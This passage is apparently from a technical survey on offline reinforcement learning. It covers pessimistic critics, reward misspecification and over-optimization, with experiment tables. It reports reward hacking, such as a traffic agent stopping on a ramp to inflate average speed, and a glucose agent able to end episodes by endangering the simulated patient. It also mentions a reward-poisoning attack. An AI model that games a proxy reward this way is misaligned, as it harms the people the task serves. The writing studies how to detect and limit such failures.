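The order matters because raising a network's prediction in one place can lower it in another, so W can contain negative numbers. Suppose an action's estimate depends on two states with weights 1 and −0.5, and the standard deviations there are 1 and 3. With shared targets, the penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate, so the agent becomes optimistic about the action because the critics are uncertain. With independent targets, the penalty is a standard deviation and cannot be negative. If the differences in the two states are uncorrelated, it is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8.

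Shared targets can turn the penalty into a bonus in very simple problems. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear critics and excluded the runs in which the values could diverge. In 221 runs, the penalty became a bonus for at least one action.

They then compared the approaches on robot data, using programs that differed by only two lines of code. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, four critics with a shared target of the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than a single critic. With four critics, a shared minimum target did as well as independent targets, but with 64 critics its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets.

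This drop seems at odds with An and colleagues' success with large ensembles. One possible reason is that the agents in the later study could also use a penalty similar to the one in conservative Q-learning. When An and colleagues added critics to conservative Q-learning, its score on the medium Hopper dataset fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100.

The difference was clearest in mazes. The data show a four-legged robot walking along arbitrary paths, and the agent has to combine pieces of them into a route to a goal. It gets a reward only near the goal, so its estimates elsewhere depend on long chains of bootstrapping. Both kinds of shared target failed completely with either 4 or 64 critics. With 64 independent critics, the agent scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets from the largest maze, where the best earlier results were 39.6 and 47.5. Ensembles that used less compute,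 including one whose critics shared all but the last layer of a network, failed in the mazes at most settings.

In these failures, the critics incorrectly estimated the value of actions under the recorded reward, which was not misspecified. Pessimism is meant to fix this kind of error, but the critics were too similar for their disagreement to reveal it.

Independent targets remove one source of shared error, but every critic's target still contains the same recorded reward r. In the analysis of wide networks, the rewards affect the critics' average estimate but do not appear in either penalty. For a fixed policy, replacing every reward in the dataset with a false one would therefore not change how much the critics disagree.

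### When data accumulate on the wrong action

In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the designers want A, which is worth 10, but the specified reward gives B a value of 14 instead of 6. Suppose the agent estimates both specified values correctly and subtracts a penalty of 20/√n. We can ignore C because its lower bound is always below 5.

| Observations of A | Observations of B | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Choice |
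|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 8 | 4 | A |
| 100 | 11 | 8 | 7.97 | A |
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 8.23 | B |
| 100 | 100 | 8 | 12 | B |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 12 | B |

With only four observations of B, pessimism leads the agent to choose A, the action the designers want. The agent avoids B only because B is rare in the data, but an experimenter who saw only this result might conclude that pessimism had corrected the reward. Eight more observations of B are enough to reverse the choice. Once B has 25 observations, no amount of data on A can make the agent choose A again, because A's lower bound is always below 10.

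The protection therefore depends on who collected the data. If people avoided B because they knew it was bad, its rarity carries some information about r*, and a pessimistic agent benefits from their judgment. A log from an agent that had already learned to exploit the specified reward would look more like the last row. Pessimism would then make B even more attractive relative to A.

The bound of Jin and colleagues can be extended to cover this case. Write M(π) for the misspecification error, S − T, of a policy π. Let π_T be the best policy under the true reward. Then

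true value of π_T − true value of π̂ ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the path of π*) + M(π̂) − M(π_T)

This bound follows from writing each true value as the specified value minus M, and from the fact that π_T cannot beat π* under the specified reward. With good coverage, the first term on the right goes to zero as data accumulate. The M terms contain no n. In the example, M is 8 for B and 0 for A, so even with unlimited data the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 8, while the actual loss is 4.

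### The sample-size test

This difference suggests that an experimenter can tell the two errors apart by training the agent on larger and larger datasets with the same specified reward. Unwanted behavior should become rarer if it came from estimation error. In the two-action example of Chen and colleagues, 100 observations of the worse action would make a wrong choice almost impossible. If the behavior came from a misspecified reward, more data will not remove it and may even cause it to appear, as happened with the twelfth observation of B.

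The test works only if the new data cover the actions in question. More episodes from a driver who never leaves the highway will not improve a critic's estimates for city streets. If the reward is learned, more preference labels can also remove sampling error from the reward model, so a clean comparison requires keeping that model fixed while adding data for the critics.

An error that persists may also come from the critic rather than the reward, since a critic may be too simple to represent the right values however much data it sees. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) lists offline learning with such critics as an open problem, in which approximation, estimation and coverage errors interact in ways theorists do not yet understand well. If a simulator is available, the experimenter can check for this by running the policy and adding up the specified reward, as Fujimoto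 and colleagues did. A large gap between that total and the critic's prediction suggests the critic is wrong. If they match and the behavior is still bad, the reward is the likelier cause.

The data themselves can also be biased. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a seller that sets each customer's price using information the customer reports. Customers who know the pricing rule misreport to get a lower price. If the seller treats the reports as true, its total losses grow in proportion to the number of customers, so it never improves, even though its reward, revenue, is exactly what it wants to maximize. The seller can fix this by charging random prices for a while, which gives customers no reason to misreport, and then using what it learns to correct for the distortion.

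## A simulated diabetes patient: pessimistic critics given the wrong reward

In the robot experiments described so far, researchers scored each agent by the reward it had trained on, so they could not see what a good optimizer does with a bad reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, then scored them with a separate reward that they designated as the true one. For one environment, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, they used SAC, which normally builds its targets from the lower of two critics' predictions.

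The glucose agents may have been pessimistic, but this cannot be determined from the published descriptions. Pan and colleagues do not state how many critics they trained. They took the environment from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which describes a form of SAC with one Q network, a separate state-value network, and no minimum over critics. MathWorks' documentation page *Soft Actor-Critic Agents* describes a version with two critics and notes that others differ.

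### The patient and the two rewards

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leads to chronic complications, and too much causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause coma or death. Fox and colleagues built their environment on a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The simulator has 30 virtual patients. Every five minutes, the agent receives a noisy glucose reading and chooses a dose of insulin. Its input includes the last four hours of readings and doses but not meals, which vary in time and size from day to day.

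The reward in the original environment is the negative of a medical risk score. The healthy range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the score assigns the same risk to readings of 70 and 280 because low glucose becomes dangerous faster than high glucose.

Fox and colleagues noticed two flaws in this reward. Because it is always negative, an agent could increase its total reward by ending the episode early, which it could do by driving the patient's glucose to a life-threatening level. They added a penalty of 100,000 for such endings. In a test on six virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of runs with a catastrophic failure from 4.2% to 0.2%. More accurate critics would not have fixed this flaw, since ending the episode early did increase the total under the original reward. The reward also had no penalty for using insulin, so the agent might use too much. They left that problem to future work.

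Pan and colleagues turned the second flaw into an experiment. Their agents trained on a measure of glycemic risk, which reflects how likely the patient is to suffer an acute hypoglycemic episode. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including both insulin and hospital visits, from the standpoint of a patient who has trouble paying for care. (Later researchers reversed these roles, so the same simulator also appears in the literature with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward.)

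Agents with larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycemia further, but they also gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for hypoglycemia at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that these agents' treatment cost more overall. At these prices, an extra 10 units a day costs $1,168 a year, so it pays for itself only if it prevents at least 0.87 visits a year.

A patient with generous insurance might well prefer the larger model's treatment, and the risk score would be a reasonable reward for that patient. The misspecification error S − T therefore depends on whose preferences r* represents.

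### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds:

- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A traffic controller might care about both commute time and acceleration, which wastes fuel, but penalize acceleration too lightly.
- Ontological misspecification: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time as a measure of congestion.
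- Scope misspecification: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

They then varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew. PPO is the algorithm from the earlier discussion of humanoid robots, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the environment at once.

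| Environment and algorithm | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward in larger agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, PPO | acceleration penalized too lightly | misweighting | no decline |
| Traffic, PPO | lane changes penalized too lightly | misweighting | abrupt drop |
| Traffic, PPO | speed replaces commute time | ontological | abrupt drop |
| Traffic, PPO | speed monitored only near a merge | scope | abrupt drop |
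| COVID response, PPO | health cost penalized too lightly | misweighting | no decline |
| COVID response, PPO | political cost ignored | ontological | abrupt drop |
| Atari Riverraid, IMPALA | smooth movement given too little weight | misweighting | no decline |
| Atari Riverraid, IMPALA | penalty for shooting | ontological | no decline |
| Glucose, SAC | health risk replaces cost | ontological | decline, not abrupt |

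Three of the four ontological rewards did harm as the networks grew, compared with one of the four misweighted rewards. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since the experimenters chose how far to distort each reward.

The abrupt drops came from changes in strategy. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car merging onto a highway, and its reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain network size, the agents stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived. In the COVID task, larger agents imposed restrictions early, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low,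 but it was politically damaging, which the proxy did not measure.

All four abrupt drops happened with PPO, while the one SAC experiment showed a smoother decline. This difference can't be attributed to pessimism, because each environment was tested with only one algorithm, and the difference could just as well come from the tasks, insulin dosing and traffic. An abrupt drop also requires a distinct strategy for the agent to switch to, such as stopping on the ramp, whereas an insulin dose can increase gradually. And the Atari agents, whose algorithm normally has a single critic, did not get worse with size.

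Changes other than network size also brought out the harm. When Pan and colleagues trained an Atari agent for longer on the misweighted reward, the proxy and true rewards first rose together, and then the true reward fell. Giving traffic agents finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent a clearer view of infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

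In three of the four environment-and-proxy pairs checked, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated across episodes, so the proxies were not obviously bad. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for the same agents early in training, so a designer who checked the proxy at the start would have overestimated how well it tracked the true reward after training.

### When better critics make things worse

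In these experiments, the actor and critic were always the same size. A larger critic can usually represent values more accurately, so the results are some evidence that true reward can fall as estimation error falls. But a larger actor can also carry out more complicated policies, and the experiments do not show how much the actor and critic each contributed to the fall in true reward.

The argument that better critics can cause harm does not depend on this experiment. An agent with accurate critics gets closer to the best policy for the specified reward. If that policy is worse under the true reward than the one the agent would otherwise have followed, the improvement in the critics has made the outcome worse. An invented example, using the prices from the glucose experiment, has three ways of dosing a patient:

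| Dosing policy | Insulin per day | Emergency visits per year | Yearly insulin cost | Yearly visit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 units | 3 | $3,504 | $4,050 | $7,554 |
| Moderate | 40 units | 1 | $4,672 | $1,350 | $6,022 |
| Heavy | 60 units | 0.5 | $7,008 | $675 | $7,683 |

Suppose the specified reward counts only emergency visits and the true reward counts total cost. A single critic badly overestimates the value of light dosing, so the agent chooses it. If a second critic corrects enough of this error to move the agent to moderate dosing, the patient has fewer emergencies and the total cost falls by $1,532 a year. If the critics then become accurate enough to reflect that heavy dosing prevents still more visits, the agent switches to heavy dosing and the yearly cost rises by $1,661, leaving it $129 higher than with the single critic.

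Correcting overestimation can therefore help at first even when the reward is wrong, because very poor policies tend to score badly under both the wrong reward and the true one. It does harm later, when the choice is between policies that the two rewards rank differently. An experimenter who stopped training at moderate dosing would correctly report that pessimism had improved the true outcome up to that point.

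But taking a minimum doesn't always make an agent a better optimizer, as the TD3 scores on HalfCheetah showed. On a dosing task where it doesn't, underestimated values might keep the agent at moderate doses for longer and so delay the harm, perhaps indefinitely.

Such a delay is a matter of luck, because the critics' disagreement depends on how well they have learned to predict risk, and the price of insulin doesn't affect it. The same underestimation could just as easily keep the agent at light doses, where optimizing either reward further would help the patient.

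Pan and colleagues did not compare agents with one, two and ten critics, so we cannot tell from their results which of these effects dominates. Even if the glucose agents did use the minimum, there was no single-critic version for comparison, so we cannot tell whether using it changed when or how far the true reward fell. Their results do show that SAC, with whatever number of critics they used, did not prevent a decline in the true reward.

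Comparing SAC with other algorithms is a poor substitute for such an experiment, because SAC also differs from them in how it explores and reuses old experience. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran SAC and four other algorithms in 15 environments and analyzed 15,247 training episodes. In controlled experiments that varied the reward function, they found that reward hacking depended significantly on how closely the reward matched the true objective and how often the agent received it.

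A direct test would be to train SAC on the risk score with different numbers of critics and record the critics' predictions, the risk score the agent achieves, and the cost of treatment. If extra critics brought the predictions closer to the achieved score while the cost rose, the experiment would show that better value estimation can do harm.

### Later experiments with the roles reversed

Later researchers using these environments mostly studied how to limit the damage from a wrong reward, and they trained their agents with PPO. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used cost as the proxy reward and the patient's health as the true reward. They compared three policies in each environment: a base policy representing ordinary, acceptable behavior, a policy trained on the proxy, and a policy trained on the true reward. The figures are median true rewards, with those for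 traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The glucose agent trained on cost saved money on insulin but let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Its true reward was more than eight times as negative as the base policy's. The same algorithm did better than the base policy when trained on the true reward, so it could learn to treat the patient. This comparison is good evidence that the cost-based reward caused the failure, but experimenters can make it only when the true reward is available.

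The small spread across five random seeds also suggests that the wrong reward, rather than estimation error, caused the poor results. Estimation errors usually differ from run to run, but the true reward of the agents trained on the glucose proxy had a standard deviation of only 1.6 around a median of −599.0. This is weaker evidence, because there may be a limit to how badly an agent can score in this simulator, which would also keep the spread small.

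Laidlaw and colleagues draw the same distinction between the two errors when they compare their work with offline reinforcement learning. They attribute the problems of offline agents to poor data coverage and those of their own agents to a misspecified reward. They add that offline algorithms might still prevent reward hacking, but leave the question to future work. Their own method keeps the agent close to the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent for the worst true reward consistent with the proxy.

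Another approach is to correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also starts with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. Its method trains an agent on the proxy, then collects preferences between episodes from this agent and from a reference policy. It learns a correction from these preferences, adds it to the proxy, and trains the agent again. The learning procedure discourages changes where the proxy already ranks a pair of episodes correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it tends to lower the reward of the worse episode rather than raise the reward of the better one.

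This bias suits a proxy that rewards bad behavior too highly. The glucose proxy instead penalizes good treatment for being expensive. The method still outperformed every alternative in that environment, including learning a reward from scratch and keeping the original proxy while holding the agent near the reference policy.

Some of the competing methods asked for preferences where the learned reward was most uncertain, so they help test whether disagreement can reveal a wrong reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave one such method their own training objective, so that it differed from their method mainly in how it chose which episodes to compare. It still needed more preferences than their method in every environment except traffic. Using uncertainty about the reward to find the proxy's mistakes was apparently less efficient than directly comparing the agent's behavior with that of a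 reference policy.

The repair succeeded because the preferences carried information about r*. In these experiments, a computer generated them from the true reward with some random noise, so they had none of the systematic bias that human judges might share. Even so, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, the true reward eventually fell in the glucose task, though performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and COVID tasks.

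## Offline agents trained on deliberately false rewards

Some offline agents behave well even when the reward is completely wrong, unlike the glucose and traffic agents, which did harm because they maximized a wrong reward well. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports that several algorithms still learned to walk, hop and handle objects from standard datasets whose rewards had been replaced with false ones. This is the strongest evidence that pessimism can protect against a misspecified reward, although much of the protection came from how people had collected and edited the data.

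### Three false rewards

Li and colleagues made three false versions of each dataset:

- zero: every reward is 0
- random: every reward is a random number between 0 and 1
- negated: every reward has its sign reversed, so the best behavior now earns the least

They trained about 16,000 agents, including those used to tune settings, and scored the results with the original reward, which serves here as the true reward.

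The experiments compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic by design and come with performance guarantees. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL) are popular in practice. Decision Transformer predicts the next action in an episode with a given total reward and is not pessimistic.

ATAC (Adversarially Trained Actor Critic) trains its critic to rate the actor's choices as low as possible compared with the recorded actions. A second term, with weight β, penalizes ratings that are inconsistent with the recorded rewards and transitions, so a smaller β makes the agent more pessimistic. The critic can therefore rate unrecorded actions very low, but the recorded rewards limit its ratings of recorded actions.

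### Scores for three simulated robots

The table shows ATAC's average scores on some of the hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah datasets. As before, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The medium-replay datasets come from many policies, and the medium-expert datasets mix mediocre and expert episodes.

| Dataset | Recorded behavior | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
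| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
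| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper dataset, agents trained on a negated reward scored twice as high as the recorded behavior and slightly higher than agents trained on the true reward. On halfcheetah, agents trained on false rewards did about as well as imitation in most cases, but much worse on the medium-expert dataset, where the agent needed the reward to tell good episodes from mediocre ones.

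Hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to have higher scores. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. In the medium hopper dataset, the average episode lasted 457 steps, but ATAC agents trained on zero rewards stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed.

More varied data improved the scores of agents trained with the true reward but lowered those of agents trained with false rewards. ATAC's score rose from 84.8 on the medium hopper dataset to 101.5 on the more varied medium-replay dataset with the true reward, but fell from 91.5 to 48.1 with the negated reward. PSPI agents trained on the medium-replay dataset with zero or negated rewards stayed up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 32.4 and 31.0, respectively. The hopper earns 1 for each step it stays up and the rest of its reward by moving forward, so these agents probably advanced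 very little.

### Why staying in the data can be enough

A pessimistic algorithm assigns a very low value to anything missing from the data, through either the count-based penalty described earlier or a critic like ATAC's. Bootstrapping carries this low value back to earlier states, so even a recorded action looks bad if it tends to lead outside the data.

With enough pessimism, the penalty for leaving the data outweighs any reward the agent could gain by leaving. Suppose a task without randomness lasts H steps and each reward is between −1 and 1. A policy that stays in the data collects at least −H, and a policy that leaves collects at most H minus the penalty. Any penalty above 2H therefore makes staying better, whatever the rewards are.

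The agent therefore solves, in effect, a constrained problem:

maximize S(π) subject to C(π) = 0

S(π) is the value of policy π under the specified reward, and C(π) is the expected discounted number of steps on which it takes an action that the data do not cover. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms approximately solve this problem when they are pessimistic enough, although none of them contains the constraint explicitly. They call the resulting incentive to stay within the data a "survival instinct". (A KL penalty, discussed later, is a more direct way to keep a policy near known behavior.)

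If every reward is zero, all policies have the same specified value, so only the constraint affects which one the agent learns. Training this way can produce better behavior than imitation, which copies recorded actions one step at a time even when they lead to a fall.

If the rewards are negated, S = −T, so a high true score is a low specified score. The hopper agents that scored 91.5 therefore did poorly at maximizing the reward they had trained on. To earn more of it, a policy would have had to depart from the behavior in the data.

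The proof covers every reward function that matches the recorded labels, so these functions can differ only where there are no data. The pessimism therefore accounts for uncertainty about unrecorded rewards but, as with the critic ensembles, not for errors in the recorded ones.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a five-by-five grid that contains a key and some lava. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. An agent that reaches the key stays there with no further penalty.

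The dataset contains 100 copies of the best route to the key and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but continues to the end if it reaches the key.

Imitation follows the more common route into the lava and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, reaches the key with the true reward and all three false ones, scoring 0.92 each time, the best possible result.

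With the negated reward, touching lava gives +1 and the route to the key gives a total of −0.92. But the episodes that reach lava end there, so the algorithm assigns the lowest allowed value to whatever comes next. If that value is −20, the lava route is worth about −19 and the agent chooses the key. The grid has no randomness, so the algorithm doesn't need the count-based penalty here.

This result depends on when the recording stops. In a hypothetical variation, recording stops when the agent reaches the key but continues after it touches lava. The route to the key then leads to an unrecorded state worth −20, so the agent walks into the lava even with the true reward. This dataset would violate the usual assumption that the data cover the whole path of the best policy. Li and colleagues warn more generally that if the bias in the data conflicts with the user's intention, even the right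 reward will not produce the right behavior.

### Positive data bias

The false rewards did little harm when almost every policy that stayed in the data was good. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias and define it for a whole class of possible specified rewards. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for the class if, for every reward in it,

true value of the best policy − true value of π ≤ ε + O(δ)

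holds for every policy π that solves the constrained problem to within a tolerance δ. The term O(δ) is at most proportional to δ. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite when ε is zero.

In the earlier example with actions A and B, ε is 0 if the dataset contains only A. If it also contains B, ε rises to 4 under the reward that overrates B, because the agent takes B (worth 6) instead of A (worth 10).

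Data from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias for any reward, because the agent can stay within the data only by acting as that policy did. Data from a mostly good expert, however, may have none. If the expert takes a terrible action once in a thousand steps, an agent trained by imitation will rarely copy it, but one trained on a false reward may choose it every time.

Data from poor policies can also have a positive bias if the longer episodes are the better ones, as is often the case when people stop a recording to prevent an accident. Positive bias also occurs when the specified reward ranks the policies in the data in the same order as the true reward, even if the two rewards differ elsewhere.

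The main theorem has these conditions:

- Every specified reward in the class is between −1 and 1.
- The data are 1/ε-positively biased for the class.
- The data cover the states and actions visited by the best policy under the true reward, and those visited by the solution to the constrained problem.
- A policy that violates the constraint by at most δ can gain only a limited amount of specified reward, κ(δ), and this gain goes to zero as δ does.
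- The algorithm is pessimistic enough for the chosen δ.

Under these conditions, with high probability,

true value of the best policy − true value of the learned policy ≤ ε + O(ι)

where ι is δ + κ(δ) plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The theorem also bounds a discounted average of the probability that the agent has left the data by ι. Stronger pessimism and more data of the same kind reduce ι, but they do not reduce ε, which depends on what behavior the data contain.

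Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust", meaning that it can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. The two conditions are hard to use as independent safeguards, because whether the data are positively biased depends on the true reward, r*. A designer who doubts the specified reward needs some other source of knowledge about r* before relying on the data.

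Their method of estimating the bias also requires the true reward. The estimate is J*/(J* − J), where J* is the best achievable return and J is the lowest true return among agents trained on the three false rewards. If the best achievable score is 100, ATAC's results imply a bias of about 12 for the medium hopper dataset and 1.7 for the medium-expert halfcheetah dataset.

### How information about the true reward got into the data

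The hopper and walker2d simulators end an episode when the robot falls, which already separates some bad behavior from good. Li and colleagues strengthened this signal by deleting the steps on which the robot fell whenever they trained on false rewards. If they had kept those steps, the data would have included falls, so an agent could have fallen while staying within the data. The negated reward would also have encouraged falling, since an early fall avoids the negative rewards of later steps.

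To isolate the effect of the deletion, they also trained agents on the true reward with the same steps missing. These are the results for the medium walker2d dataset:

| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
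| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.6 | not tested | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

Deleting the falls from the data barely affected ATAC and PSPI, and the false rewards then lowered their scores by roughly 8 to 14 points. CQL failed with false rewards, but it also failed with the true reward after the deletion, so its result is weak evidence about reward errors. Decision Transformer's performance barely changed with the reward, even though it has no pessimism. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it does not explicitly maximize return.

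On hopper data from a random policy, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward, 22.6 with zero rewards and 18.4 with random ones. Most of the apparent benefit of false rewards came from the deletion, which alone raised the true-reward score to 18.8.

Li and colleagues also used true scores to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, except for Decision Transformer, which has no such setting. For each dataset and reward, they tried up to four combinations of settings and kept the one that performed best. A designer without access to r* could not tune an agent this way.

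They ran similar experiments on 15 simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks from the Meta-World collection. Each dataset had 10 episodes from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it. An episode ended with a special marker if the arm succeeded, and timed out after 500 steps if it did not. The table gives ATAC's success rates, in percent, on goals that were not in the data. The last row gives averages over all 15 tasks.

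| Task | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg from the side | 58 | 82 | 88 | 92 |
| Push an object | 19 | 48 | 48 | 27 |
| Insert an object by hand | 39 | 80 | 36 | 61 |
| Open a drawer | 88 | 72 | 35 | 69 |
| Average of 15 tasks | 71 | 73 | 72 | 71 |

False rewards hardly changed the average score. The true reward beat imitation by only two points on average, so these tasks were a weak test of whether the reward mattered. On some tasks, though, agents trained on false rewards clearly outperformed imitation. This is impressive because the negated reward was never below zero, so failed episodes generally earned higher totals by lasting longer.

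The success marker, which Li and colleagues added, gave the agents information about the true goal that the false rewards did not contain. In the original Meta-World, all episodes last 500 steps whether or not the agent succeeds, and they note that such data generally have no positive bias.

Designers can also use this effect deliberately. Li and colleagues took the data for 16 safety tasks, deleted every step that incurred a safety cost, and trained ordinary ATAC agents on the rest. The agents stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialized method for each task did so on 7. On the four circling tasks, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. The reward did not need a safety term because the researchers had built that requirement into their choice of data.

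Pessimism still partly explains the agents' success. An agent trained by imitation on the same key-and-lava data walked into the lava, and on the medium hopper dataset imitation scored 53.3, while ATAC scored above 90 with every false reward. Pessimism made the agents stay close to the data, and whether that was good depended on the people and simulators that produced the data.

### Where the protection fails

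An agent that ignores a wrong reward may also ignore a correct one. If designers had wanted the behavior that the negated hopper reward encourages, the medium-dataset experiment would have failed, because the agent kept hopping forward despite having the right reward. Li and colleagues warn that, in practice, an agent may learn racial or gender biases from its data that relabeling the rewards will not easily correct.

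An adversary might do more harm than zero, random or negated rewards would by picking rewards that favor a particular bad behavior already in the data. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an attack that corrupts recorded rewards, which can work only if offline agents are sometimes sensitive to them.

Other researchers had noticed the phenomenon earlier. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) used zero and average rewards to find benchmarks on which the reward mattered. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, reported similar tests with the advantage-weighted regression algorithm. On the medium hopper dataset, agents scored 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 when every reward was the dataset's average. In a medium-sized maze, they scored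 134.6 with the true reward but only 34.5 with zero rewards, less than a random policy's 44.8. The maze data recorded trips to randomly chosen places, so an agent could not learn where to go just by staying close to the data.

Shin and colleagues also show that their algorithm reduces to imitation when all rewards are zero. Its success on the hopper data is therefore evidence that the recorded behavior was good enough to copy, and pessimism is not needed to explain that success.

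Later researchers have largely accepted the finding and treated it as a problem with benchmarks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets chosen because agents cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids the older robot datasets as its main test because agents can learn those tasks from such rewards.

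Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built the datasets used in the 2025 work in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Some of the datasets cover the same Meta-World tasks that Li and colleagues used, but contain experience collected while an agent was still learning. On the box-closing task, IQL in Li and colleagues' experiments succeeded 58% of the time with the true reward and 54% with zero rewards. On the 2024 data, IQL succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward but only 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 preference comparisons.

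The two experiments differ in both their false rewards and their data, so their results do not isolate the effect of the data. They show that pessimistic training offers little protection on some datasets even when the reward model learned from real information about the task. Choi and colleagues raised the success rate to 52% by arranging the same number of comparisons into ranked lists and changing how the model turns scores into preferences. With 1,000 comparisons, the success rate reached 89%. They used IQL throughout, so the improvement came from a better estimate of the reward.

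## Reward-model ensembles tested on synthetic preferences

The experiments so far applied pessimism to predictions of future reward, and every critic learned from the same reward. Coste and colleagues applied it to the reward itself. They trained five reward models and optimized a language model against a cautious combination of the five scores. If one reward model overrates a response and another does not, the lower score can correct an error in the reward, which a second critic cannot do.

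### A large model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization takes many judgments of which responses are really better. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of responses, or 30 cents a pair. Coste and colleagues scored up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. At 30 cents each, human judgments of all of them would have cost $3.75 million.

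Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a gold model of 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. The response it scored higher always counted as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

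They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by d, the square root of its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, and the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both reduced the decline.

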